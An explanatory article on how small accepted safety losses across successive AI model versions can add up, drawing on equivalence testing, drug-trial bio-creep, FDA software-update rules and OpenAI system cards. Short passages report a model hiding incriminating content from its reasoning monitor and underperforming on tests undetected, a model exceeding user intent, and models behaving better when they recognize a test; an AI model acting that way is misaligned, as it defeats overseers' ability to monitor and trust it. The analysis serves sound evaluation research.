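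Weaker tests therefore let evaluators call models comparable more often. With 100 prompts per model instead of 1,000, the evaluators in the example would flag the first drop about 5% of the time instead of 16%.

Some real test sets may be smaller still. OpenAI's scores for extremism in these two cards are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests a set of 53 prompts. If that is right, the paired test that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 Instant could flag a drop only if at least six prompts changed from safe to unsafe responses, a loss of 11 points. The score fell from 100% to 94.3%, which would be three prompts, and OpenAI did not mark the change as significant.

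An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two models are equivalent. Evaluators first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large and declare the models equivalent only if the data contradict this assumption in both directions. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. If they care only about whether the new model is worse, they can run a non-inferiority test, which checks only that side. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a 95% interval for both kinds of test.

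Suppose the first comparison in the example gives a measured loss of one point, with a 90% interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 0.7. With a margin of two points, the evaluators have shown neither a difference nor equivalence. Lakens calls this result "undetermined", and it should be common in tests of this size. Even if two identical models each handled 95% of prompts safely, a test with 1,000 prompts per model would establish equivalence within two points only about 32% of the time. Raising that rate to 80% would take about 2,000 prompts per model, or about 8,100 with a margin of one point.

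Tests against a preset margin seem to be rare. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to cut running costs, performs as well as the original. None of the claims had a numerical margin set in advance. Medicine had the same problem in the 1990s. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies of equivalence, in which 67% claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference.

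Singh also gives sample sizes for comparisons that test both models on the same questions. The typical pair in his data has different results on 12% of questions, and for a margin of two points he calculates that such a pair needs 1,855 questions. But that sample size gives an 80% chance of success only in a one-sided test. Lakens's formula, which allows for both sides, gives about 2,570.

If a test is so easy that nearly every model passes nearly every prompt, a less safe version will look equivalent to its predecessor, and adding more prompts will not fix this. The European Medicines Agency warns of a similar problem in clinical trials. A trial with little ability to detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, so it favors a finding of equivalence. OpenAI introduced harder prompts because models had come close to the top score on its earlier tests.

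A good equivalence test also limits the loss at only one step. With 10,000 prompts per model and a two-point margin, a version that had truly lost one point would pass the first comparison about 93% of the time, and correctly, because the loss is within the margin. How often such losses build up depends on the approval rule, which researchers have studied in simulations.

### Measures that add up and measures that do not

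A limit on each step limits the total change only if the measure of difference obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, such as "the response is unsafe". This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the first and last models is at most the sum of the distances at each step. If each of ten steps has a distance of at most 0.01, the total is at most 0.1, and the chance of an unsafe response to that prompt cannot have changed by more than ten percentage points. The ten-version example reaches this limit exactly if we count only whether a response is safe.

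Evaluators cannot list every possible response, so they need something easier to measure. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, uses the share of requests for which two consecutive versions produce different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. This share also obeys the triangle inequality if evaluators use the same requests throughout, because any request whose outcome differs between the first and last versions must have changed outcome at some step. The measure misses changes in the content of an answer, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

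Counting changed results also reveals differences that cancel out in an overall score. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models. The two models had identical scores in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure, does not obey the triangle inequality. It is the average, over one model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of that model's probability of giving the response to the other model's. Developers often use it in training to keep a model close to its starting point.

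For example, the divergence between two normal distributions with a variance of 1 is half the square of the distance between their means. Shifting the mean by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.1²/2 = 0.005, so the divergences of ten such shifts in the same direction sum to 0.05. But together the shifts move the mean by 1.0, so the divergence between the first distribution and the last is 1²/2 = 0.5, ten times the sum.

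| Measure | One shift of 0.1 | Sum of ten shifts | First compared directly with last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With a hundred shifts, the total divergence would be a hundred times the sum of the individual divergences. For other kinds of distribution the ratio can be even larger, and no fixed multiple of the sum is an upper bound in every case. A developer who keeps each version's divergence from its predecessor very small may therefore underestimate how far the lineage has moved.

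Total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the divergence. A divergence of 0.005 per step therefore limits the total variation distance to at most 0.05 per step and at most 0.5 after ten steps. The true figure in the example is 0.38, so the bound holds but is loose.

### Trade-offs across several measures

Developers test models on many measures, and most new versions improve on some and get worse on others. A rule that accepts a version if it beats its predecessor on most measures can, over several versions, lower the scores on all of them. Suppose there are three measures, and each version gains one point on two of them and loses three points on the third, so the rule accepts it. If the loss falls on a different measure each time, then after three versions every score is one point lower than at the start.

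A rule based on the average avoids that problem, but it lets one measure keep falling as long as others rise. Over three versions of OpenAI's Instant model, the score for nonviolent illicit behavior rose from 65.6% to 92.1%, while the score for graphic violence fell from 88.9% to 78.1%, meaning the share of unsafe responses in that category nearly doubled. OpenAI reported that the third version did better than the first on average. A simple average of the eight published scores is slightly lower for the third version, at 90.5% compared with 90.9%, so the result evidently depends on how much weight each measure gets.

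*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also reports a change that affected only some aspects of behavior, so a single overall score would have missed it.

Testing each measure separately causes more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on two identical models, at least one will falsely flag a drop about 40% of the time. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test, but with the standard correction for 20 tests, the chance of catching the first drop in the ten-version example would fall from 16% to about 2%.

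### Steady declines, reversals and sudden drops

OpenAI tests how often its models avoid unsafe output when given disallowed text and images. In one category, hateful content, the score fell steadily over five successive versions, from 99.8% to 99.7%, 99.4%, 99.2% and finally 98.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate of unsafe output therefore rose sevenfold, from 0.2% to 1.4%, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the last two versions.

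If each score came from 1,000 separate prompts, none of the four steps would be statistically significant, but the difference between the first and last versions would have a z-score of about 3. But this series is one of 15 measures of unsafe content in the card, and it stands out because it fell at every step. Even with no real change, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one of the 15 would do so.

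Most of the other measures move up and down. For gore, the same five versions scored 81.2%, 60.4%, 79.7%, 82.7% and 76.5%. The third scored much higher than the second but still lower than the first. For sexual content, OpenAI reported a significant drop from the fourth version to the fifth, but the fifth still scored higher than the first (91.4% against 88.8%). Comparing a version only with its predecessor can therefore make it look better or worse than it would in a comparison with the whole lineage.

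Studies of several developers' models also find that some model families improved between versions while others got worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that attempts to get harmful responses succeeded more often against newer GPT and Claude models than against older ones, but less often against newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Among the GPT models, success rose by 18% for attacks that used images but fell by 4% for text-only attacks, so evaluators who tested only text would have seen an improvement.

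Sometimes the whole decline happens in one step. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), three versions in a row score 100% on extremism and the fourth scores 92.5%. Comparing the fourth with the first or the third shows the same 7.5-point drop, so the predecessor is as useful a reference model as the older versions. But evaluators have to catch a sudden drop when it happens, because if they accept it, the next version will be compared with the lower score.

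Developers need to check whether a lower score reflects worse behavior. GPT-5.5's score for hateful content fell from 94.3% to 86.8%, but OpenAI traced the fall to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations.

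## Simulated rules for approving updates

Drug regulators faced the problem of small accepted losses long before AI developers did. When a drug already prevents death or serious illness, researchers usually cannot ethically give trial patients a placebo. They compare a new drug with the existing one and try to rule out a loss of effectiveness larger than a set limit, called the non-inferiority margin. A drug that passes may become the comparison for the next trial, and after several trials the latest drug may work no better than a placebo. Statisticians call this gradual loss bio-creep. They have simulated how it builds up and which approval rules prevent it, first for drugs and later for medical software that manufacturers keep updating.

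### Bio-creep in drug trials

Wide margins make bio-creep more likely. Many antibiotic makers wanted a margin of 15 percentage points because it let them run small trials, as Fleming (2007) explains in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*. If the standard drug cures 80% of patients, a trial with this margin and 300 patients has a 90% chance of passing an equally good drug and an 18% chance of passing one that cures only 70%. Fleming warns that two or three generations of such trials could bring ineffective drugs to market.

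His example is a series of antifungal drugs for patients with a fever and too few white blood cells. The original drug won approval in the 1970s based on trials with fewer than 100 patients. Its successor matched it in a later trial, with a success rate of 49% for both. A third drug, voriconazole, then did worse than the successor, with a success rate of 23.7% against 30.1%. An FDA advisory committee judged this evidence inadequate in 2001. If the allowed margin had been 15 or 20 points, voriconazole would have passed, and a fourth drug would have needed only to come close to voriconazole.

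The second drug's success rate was 49% in one trial and 30.1% in the next, partly because researchers had changed the definition of a persistent fever, so nobody could calculate the total loss by comparing the published results. AI developers have the same problem when they replace an old set of test prompts with a harder one.

A non-inferiority trial can also mislead if the standard drug has stopped working. Fleming gives the example of vancomycin, an antibiotic that some bacteria have become resistant to. A new antibiotic may do as well as vancomycin against those bacteria only because neither drug has any effect.

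In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of 11 trials. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the other ten compared a new drug with the current standard. A new drug passed if its trial showed that it kept at least half of the standard's benefit over a placebo. They ran 1,000 chains for each combination of settings and counted how many led to approval of a drug that was harmful or had almost no benefit.

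Bio-creep was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. At most 6% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and in most settings fewer than 1% did. However, the simulated rule was stricter than a simple comparison with the predecessor. A new drug replaced the standard only if its estimated benefit was higher than the standard's. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also estimated each drug's benefit over a placebo by adding up the results back to the first trial. The uncertainty added up too, so the test became harder to pass as the chain grew.

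The results were worse when the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell steadily, from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Up to 16.3% of chains then approved an ineffective drug, and up to 4.9% approved a harmful one. Bigger trials also helped less. When the analysis also ignored uncertainty about the standard drug's effect, up to 48% of chains approved an ineffective drug.

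In one setting, the new drugs' average benefit stayed fixed throughout each chain, and no chain approved an ineffective drug. When the average was instead slightly below the benefit of whichever drug was then the standard, 23% of chains approved an ineffective drug. This second setting is especially relevant to AI models because a version trained from its predecessor's weights is likely to inherit its losses.

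Chains that went wrong also tended to begin with an overestimate of the first drug's benefit. The ineffective drugs usually appeared late, around the ninth trial.

Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, found that the risk could be great even when the standard drug's effect stayed constant. This is less reassuring than Everson-Stewart and Emerson's conclusion, probably mainly because the two pairs defined failure differently. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted drugs that were hardly better than a placebo, or worse. Odem-Davis and Fleming considered cases in which losing too much of the standard's effect does harm, such as a pneumonia antibiotic that is much less effective than the best one available. Their definition suits AI safety better, because a large loss of safe behavior matters even if the new version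 is still safer than a model with no safety training.

Odem-Davis and Fleming recommend comparing each new drug with the best available treatment, regardless of which drug is newest. They would base the margin on that treatment's estimated effect and allow for error and bias in the estimate. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on trials of migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins on the placebo-controlled trials of the comparison drug.

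Poorly run trials make bio-creep easier. If 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. Switching hides a real difference between the treatments by making the two groups more alike. Random grading errors would have the same effect in an AI evaluation, because they shrink the measured gap between two models.

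### How often bio-creep happens

*New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined FDA's use of non-inferiority trials. The GAO found no evidence of bio-creep, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO issues report on non inferiority studies finds no evidence of biocreep* (2010). Psychiatric News' *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design* says the GAO credited FDA with keeping the risk low.

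Fleming is more worried about antibiotics. After generations of non-inferiority trials, the FDA had approved more than a dozen each for middle-ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. He suspects that some of them don't help these patients. But that would not prove that the drugs got worse over time, because the early ones may not have worked either.

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected the results of 63 registered trials. The new treatments did better on average than the standard ones, so Beryl and Vach concluded that a general decline was not imminent. But they warned that an individual treatment could pass a trial even if it was worse than the standard.

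In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, the same team (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) estimated how much protection the margins in 174 real trials provided. The estimate depends on how many of the treatments entering such trials are assumed to be worse than the standard. If 69% are worse, then on average 52% of those that pass are worse too, and if half are, the figure falls to 36%. The positive average in the registered trials suggests that the lower figure is closer to the truth. But both studies looked at trials one at a time, so they cannot show how much effectiveness has changed over a whole chain of drugs.

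*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the same concern about stents and artificial valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation.

### Rules for medical software

In 2019 the FDA proposed a new way to regulate changes to medical software that uses machine learning. A manufacturer would describe in advance what it might change and how it would check each change. Once the FDA had accepted the plan, the manufacturer could release updates without further review. The proposal did not specify how the checks should work, so Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) designed and simulated several rules in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*.

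The simulated software classifies patients as having a disease or not. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears. Both run from 0 to 1. An update is acceptable if it scores no more than the margin ε below the old version on every measure and higher than the old version on at least one. If m is the old version's score on a measure and m′ is the new version's, this means m′ ≥ m − ε for every measure and m′ > m for at least one.

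Under this definition, an update can be acceptable compared with its predecessor but not with the original version. Suppose the original scores 0.80 on both sensitivity and specificity, and the margin is 0.05. An update with a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.81 is acceptable. A second update that scores 0.77 on both is acceptable compared with the first, because its sensitivity is higher and its specificity is only 0.04 lower. But it is worse than the original on both measures, so it would fail a direct comparison.

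In the simulations, the manufacturer proposes a new version at regular intervals. Each version is tested on patient data that arrived after it was proposed, so it cannot have been trained on those data. Testing continues as more data arrive, until the version passes or reaches a deadline. The manufacturer can use earlier results to design the next version, which increases the risk of bio-creep.

Feng and colleagues compared six rules:

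| Rule | What a new version must show before release |
|---|---|
| Fixed | No new version is ever released |
| Blind | Nothing |
| Reset | It is acceptable compared with the last approved version |
| Baseline | It is acceptable compared with the first version |
| BAC (bad approval count) | It is acceptable compared with every approved version, under an error budget |
| BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | The same as for BAC, but the budget grows when versions improve |

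If the tests make no mistakes, no measure can fall more than the margin below its best score among approved versions under BAC and BABR. For example, if sensitivity rises from 0.80 to 0.90, every later version must reach at least 0.85. Under Baseline, a later version could fall back to 0.75 if its specificity was higher than the first version's.

### How the error budget works

Even a good test sometimes passes a bad version by luck. Reset and Baseline use a 5% error level, so a version that should fail a comparison has at most a 5% chance of passing it. If a manufacturer proposes 20 bad versions, one could be expected to pass.

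BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. Feng and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Each proposed version receives a share of this limit, which is the highest chance of wrongly approving it that the tests may allow. The expected number of bad approvals cannot exceed the sum of the shares, so the rule keeps the sum for the current window at or below 0.2.

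With one proposal at each time point and equal shares, each version would get about 0.013, roughly a quarter of the error level under Reset. A smaller share means a stricter test, so a good version needs more data to pass. When a test drops out of the window, its share becomes available for new proposals.

Feng and colleagues compare each new version with many predecessors in order, from the oldest to the newest, and stop at the first failure. A bad version can be wrongly approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. The chance of that is no more than the version's share of the budget, however many comparisons follow, so adding predecessors doesn't use up the budget faster.

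The length of the window is a compromise. If it never ended, no share would become available again, and the tests would become so strict that almost nothing could pass. A very short window would let errors pile up over the years. Even the 15-point window allows an average of one bad approval every 75 time points, so the budget only slows the build-up of errors. Feng and colleagues accept that their rules cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement, and suggest adding a thorough expert review every couple of years.

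BABR increases its budget for bad approvals when the software is clearly improving. An approved version becomes a "benchmark" if it is no worse than the previous benchmark on any measure and better on at least one. Because this test has no margin, a version that passes it against the latest benchmark would also pass against every earlier one, so only the latest comparison is needed. The budget for bad approvals is 0.2 multiplied by one plus the number of new benchmarks in the window, so three new benchmarks give a budget of 0.8. A separate budget limits the number of versions that become benchmarks by mistake.

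Feng and colleagues counted benchmarks because a manufacturer could easily inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that were each acceptable compared with the other.

BABR suits software where an occasional bad update does limited harm that later improvements can offset. It is a poor fit for the most serious AI risks, because several good versions do not make up for releasing one that helps someone build a weapon.

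### Results of the simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 0.05 on both measures. The sensitivity figures below come from the full table of results in the preprint, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019). Specificity followed a similar pattern.

| Rule | Slowly worsening proposals: final score | Rising and falling proposals: final score | Training on more data: average over the run | Large improvements: average over the run |
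|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Blind | Omitted | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

The slowly worsening proposals were designed to cause bio-creep over 200 time points. Each proposal was 0.025 worse on either sensitivity or specificity, in alternation, and 0.0125 better on the other. Every proposal was acceptable compared with the version then in use. Under Reset, the manufacturer released about nine updates on average. By the end, specificity had fallen from 0.787 to 0.719 and sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.715, so the software missed about a third more patients with the disease. Under BAC and BABR, the manufacturer released only about one update on average, and both measures stayed near 0.78. Baseline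 did about as well. Blind is missing from this column because its versions always ended up useless.

Baseline failed when the quality of the proposals rose and fell. They improved for 15 time points, then alternated between declining for ten time points and improving for ten. Once the software had become much better than the first version, almost any proposal could beat that version, including one that lost most of the gains. Under Baseline, the manufacturer released about 42 updates and ended with a score of 0.749, compared with 0.799 under BAC and BABR and 0.801 under Reset.

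Reset probably did well here because both measures rose and fell together, so a proposal that made the model worse could not show the improvement on one measure that an acceptable update needs. Reset is vulnerable to trade-offs between measures. A developer who asks only whether a new version is "no worse" than the last lacks even the protection of requiring an improvement, because a version that loses a little on every measure can pass.

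A regulator can also choose a reference that moves less often than it does under Reset. In China, retraining on new data requires a new registration if the software's performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Smaller updates between registrations do not change the reference.

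### The cost in slower improvement

BAC and BABR did well in both simulations in which performance could decline, but their stricter tests delayed good updates. In the third simulation, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of patient data. Final sensitivity was about 0.95 or 0.96 under every rule that allowed updates, but average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.825 for BAC and BABR, 0.840 for Reset and 0.922 for Blind. Rejecting a good update did little lasting harm because later versions improved enough to pass, but patients got less accurate results in the meantime.

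The fourth simulation was designed to disadvantage BAC and BABR. Each proposal was four points better on both measures than the version in use, so a delayed manufacturer could not catch up with one big improvement. The size of the resulting loss is unclear because the preprint's text and table disagree. The text reports an average gap of 4% between the final models under BABR and Reset, but the table lists a final score of 0.802 for both. The journal article repeats the 4% figure and moves the results to a supplement.

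In the preprint's table, every rule that allowed updates, even Blind, ended at about 0.80, so the averages over the run are a better guide to speed than the final scores. BABR averaged 0.757, 1.3 points below Reset's average of about 0.770. BABR did slightly better than BAC because frequent improvements enlarged its budget.

These drawbacks seem small next to the seven points lost under Reset in the first simulation, but the comparison depends on what manufacturers propose. Strict rules mostly cause delay if almost every proposal is a real improvement, but they prevent a large loss if many proposals improve one measure but worsen another. The simulations do not show which situation is more common.

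### Changing conditions

The guarantees for BAC and BABR assume that the patient population stays the same. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption in a fifth simulation, in which scores rose and fell over time and every proposal was worse on average than the version in use. BAC still made few errors when the versions' scores rose and fell together, because their ranking did not change. When the ranking kept changing, some bad versions looked better when they were tested. The average score under BAC was then 0.687, compared with about 0.712 for leaving the first version in place.

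Feng's follow-up study, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), judges a rule by the total risk that builds up while it is in use. Counting bad approvals makes little sense if the best version changes from month to month, because an approval that looks bad now may look good later. Feng also began a joint project with FDA staff in December 2020, which the agency describes in *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*.

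General-purpose AI models face changing conditions too, because people keep finding new ways around their safety training. A version that resists last year's attacks better than its predecessor may do worse against this year's, so evaluators would need to test the older versions against the new attacks.

### Applying the rules to general-purpose models

The simulated software had two measures, while a system card may report dozens. Requiring an acceptable result on every measure becomes much harder as the number grows. For example, an unchanged version with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent non-inferiority tests has only a 12% chance of passing them all. Evaluators would need much larger tests or would have to choose a few measures that matter most. The requirement to improve on at least one measure becomes easier to meet as the number grows, so it gives less protection.

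The rules also need a steady supply of new data with known answers. In the first simulation, 200 new patients were available at the start, and the number grew by ten at each time point, to about 2,200 by the end. AI evaluators can write new prompts more easily than hospitals can collect new patient data, but they have to keep the prompts out of training and grade the responses reliably. If they reuse the same prompts for every version, the developer may gradually adapt its models to them, and the error budget's guarantees no longer hold.

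Dangerous capabilities are harder to fit into the rules, which assume that higher scores are better. Evaluators could reverse the scale, so that a model scores higher if it is less able to help with a cyberattack. Under BAC, each new version would then have to stay within the margin of the approved version least capable at this task. That would prevent a slow rise in the capability, but general improvements usually raise it, so the rule would soon block most new models.

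Finally, all these rules rely entirely on test scores, so none protects against a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test.

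## How AI developers compare new models with earlier ones

OpenAI compares a new ChatGPT model with the one it will replace, much as under Feng and colleagues' Reset rule. But OpenAI's published comparisons have no numerical margin, and a decline does not by itself stop a release. OpenAI also goes beyond Reset by often publishing scores for several older models alongside the new model's, and by rating dangerous capabilities against thresholds that do not depend on any earlier model.

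### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

The lineage starts with GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI already considered its standard test for disallowed content too easy. OpenAI released an update on October 3. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the update with the August 15 version, partly using new tests of emotional reliance and mental health that OpenAI had created for the launch.

ChatGPT has had two main kinds of model since then. Instant models answer quickly, while Thinking models reason at length in writing before answering. The table lists the main comparisons from 2026.

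| Release | Reference model | Main declines in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | Sexual content, self-harm |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March) | GPT-5.2 Thinking | One kind of prompt injection (slight) |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Extremism, hateful content |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | Extremism (not marked as significant) |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | GPT-5.5 | Going beyond what the user intended |
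| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | Gore, sexual content, simulated self-harm conversations |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | How much its written reasoning reveals |

OpenAI released all seven. Some of the declines were small, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 still went beyond the user's intent only rarely.

Developers sometimes choose a baseline from further back because a model line skipped a version number. There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main baseline. There was also no GPT-5.4 Instant, so OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI also generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with more computing power per answer. It tests Pro separately only where it thinks the extra power could matter.

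Updates have become so frequent that a model can have several predecessors within weeks. OpenAI published safety information about GPT-6 Luna, one of its smaller models, on September 22, 2026, and then published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists another Luna update dated October 29.

OpenAI also compared GPT-5.4 Thinking with an earlier model under more ordinary conditions, so that it did not rely only on unusually hard prompts. It took real conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the results. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100 replies. Because the older model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation, the test cannot show how the conversation would have developed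 with the new model.

### A decline that depends on the reference

Developers can watch a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to deceive the user. OpenAI measures how well a second model can detect misbehavior from the reasoning, and calls this monitorability. On average, GPT-5.4 Thinking was slightly more monitorable than GPT-5.2 Thinking, its official reference model, but somewhat less monitorable than the older GPT-5 Thinking.

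Two groups of tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory, accounted for much of the gap with GPT-5. After reading samples, OpenAI concluded that much of the decline probably came from flaws in the grading. For example, the monitor sometimes flagged behavior as suspicious when the answer grader was looking for a narrower kind of failure. OpenAI said it would leave both tests out of later system cards until it had improved them. Fixing flawed tests is sensible, but leaving them out also removes two measures for comparing later models with GPT-5.

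Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported another decline in monitorability, this time relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could also underperform on tests without getting caught when researchers told it to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

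The same system card reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. But where the monitor relies on a model's reasoning, a model that reveals less in that reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra also respected security restrictions more often, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

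### Thresholds that do not move with each release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, gives some protection against a gradual rise in dangerous capabilities. It defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For instance, a model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. This definition does not depend on the predecessor's score.

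OpenAI's capability ratings have risen across successive models. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that level.

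A capability that keeps rising in small steps will eventually cross a fixed threshold. The protection a threshold offers depends on testing each version, which OpenAI does not always do.

### The GPT-5.6 update of August 2026

On August 6, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The two models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI had updated in May and June. OpenAI ran several of these versions on the same tests and reported the scores below, which are the percentages of responses that did not break its policies. The last column compares August with June.

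| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 | Worse |
| Sexual content | 88.8 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 | Worse |
| Sexual content involving minors | 87.2 | 99.1 | 93.9 | 92.2 | Comparable |
| Extremism | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.6 | Comparable |
| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 84.6 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 | Comparable |
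| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 81.6 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 | Worse |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 98.7 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.1 | Comparable |

The prompts are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI also runs these tests without the outside filters that protect ChatGPT users. One of these filters blocks graphic erotic content, which partly offsets the lower score on sexual content.

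The most troubling of the three declines is in the simulated conversations, where a simulated user talks with the model at length and adapts to its answers. The share of the model's messages that broke the self-harm policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The simulated users may be unrealistic, or the live experiment may have included too few of the rare conversations in which the model fails. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate why the simulated and live results differed.

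The scores for sexual content involving minors come close to a real case of cumulative drift. The August model was "comparable" with the June model, but the score had already fallen between May and June, so August was 6.9 points below May. The published fractions fit a set of about 115 prompts, which would mean one unsafe response in May, seven in June and nine in August. With those numbers, a direct comparison of August with May would probably have found a significant decline. However, searching eight categories for the worst pair of versions will turn up some large gaps by chance, and the August model did better than the first release of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 82.9%.

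OpenAI's model lineage did not decline overall during these months. The simple average score across the eight categories of disallowed text fell from 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 86.4% for the first GPT-5.5 Instant, then rose to 94.2% for both the May and June updates. It fell to 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, reversing part of that gain.

Factual error rates fell by roughly 60% on all three of OpenAI's prompt sets, and the score on a test of medical questions from clinicians rose from 38.4 to 54.0. OpenAI gives no rule for weighing such gains against worse results on self-harm or gore, so outsiders cannot tell how large a decline would have blocked the release.

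Calling two models "comparable" can hide gains as well as losses. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences in its tests for users under 18, although the score on eating disorders rose from 63.5% in June to 80.8% in August. If a 17-point rise was not significant, the test probably had fewer than about 50 prompts, and it could equally miss a fall of that size.

### Two reference models for one release

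OpenAI used a different reference when it considered dangerous capabilities. It compared the August models with the July versions of GPT-5.6, which remained in use in its coding tools. It ran many of the capability tests again, and the new Sol model exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests for High biological capability. But it took other conclusions from the July assessment:

- It did not run the tests for AI self-improvement, because Sol had similar capabilities to the July version "across several intelligence evaluations" and that version was below High.
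- It judged both models to be below Critical in cybersecurity because their measured capabilities were similar to those of the July versions, which were also below Critical. The results came from nearly finished versions of the August models.
- It skipped one of three tests for Critical biological capability. Sol had already scored below the threshold on the other two, so under OpenAI's majority rule the third could not change the result.

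The last of these is harmless as long as the majority rule is sound, because it relies on new results. The first two work like a 510(k) submission, since they apply a finding about the older model to the new one because the two are similar. That was probably safe here because the models were only a month apart. If OpenAI did the same at every update, it could end up relying on a very old finding even though each comparison looked reasonable.

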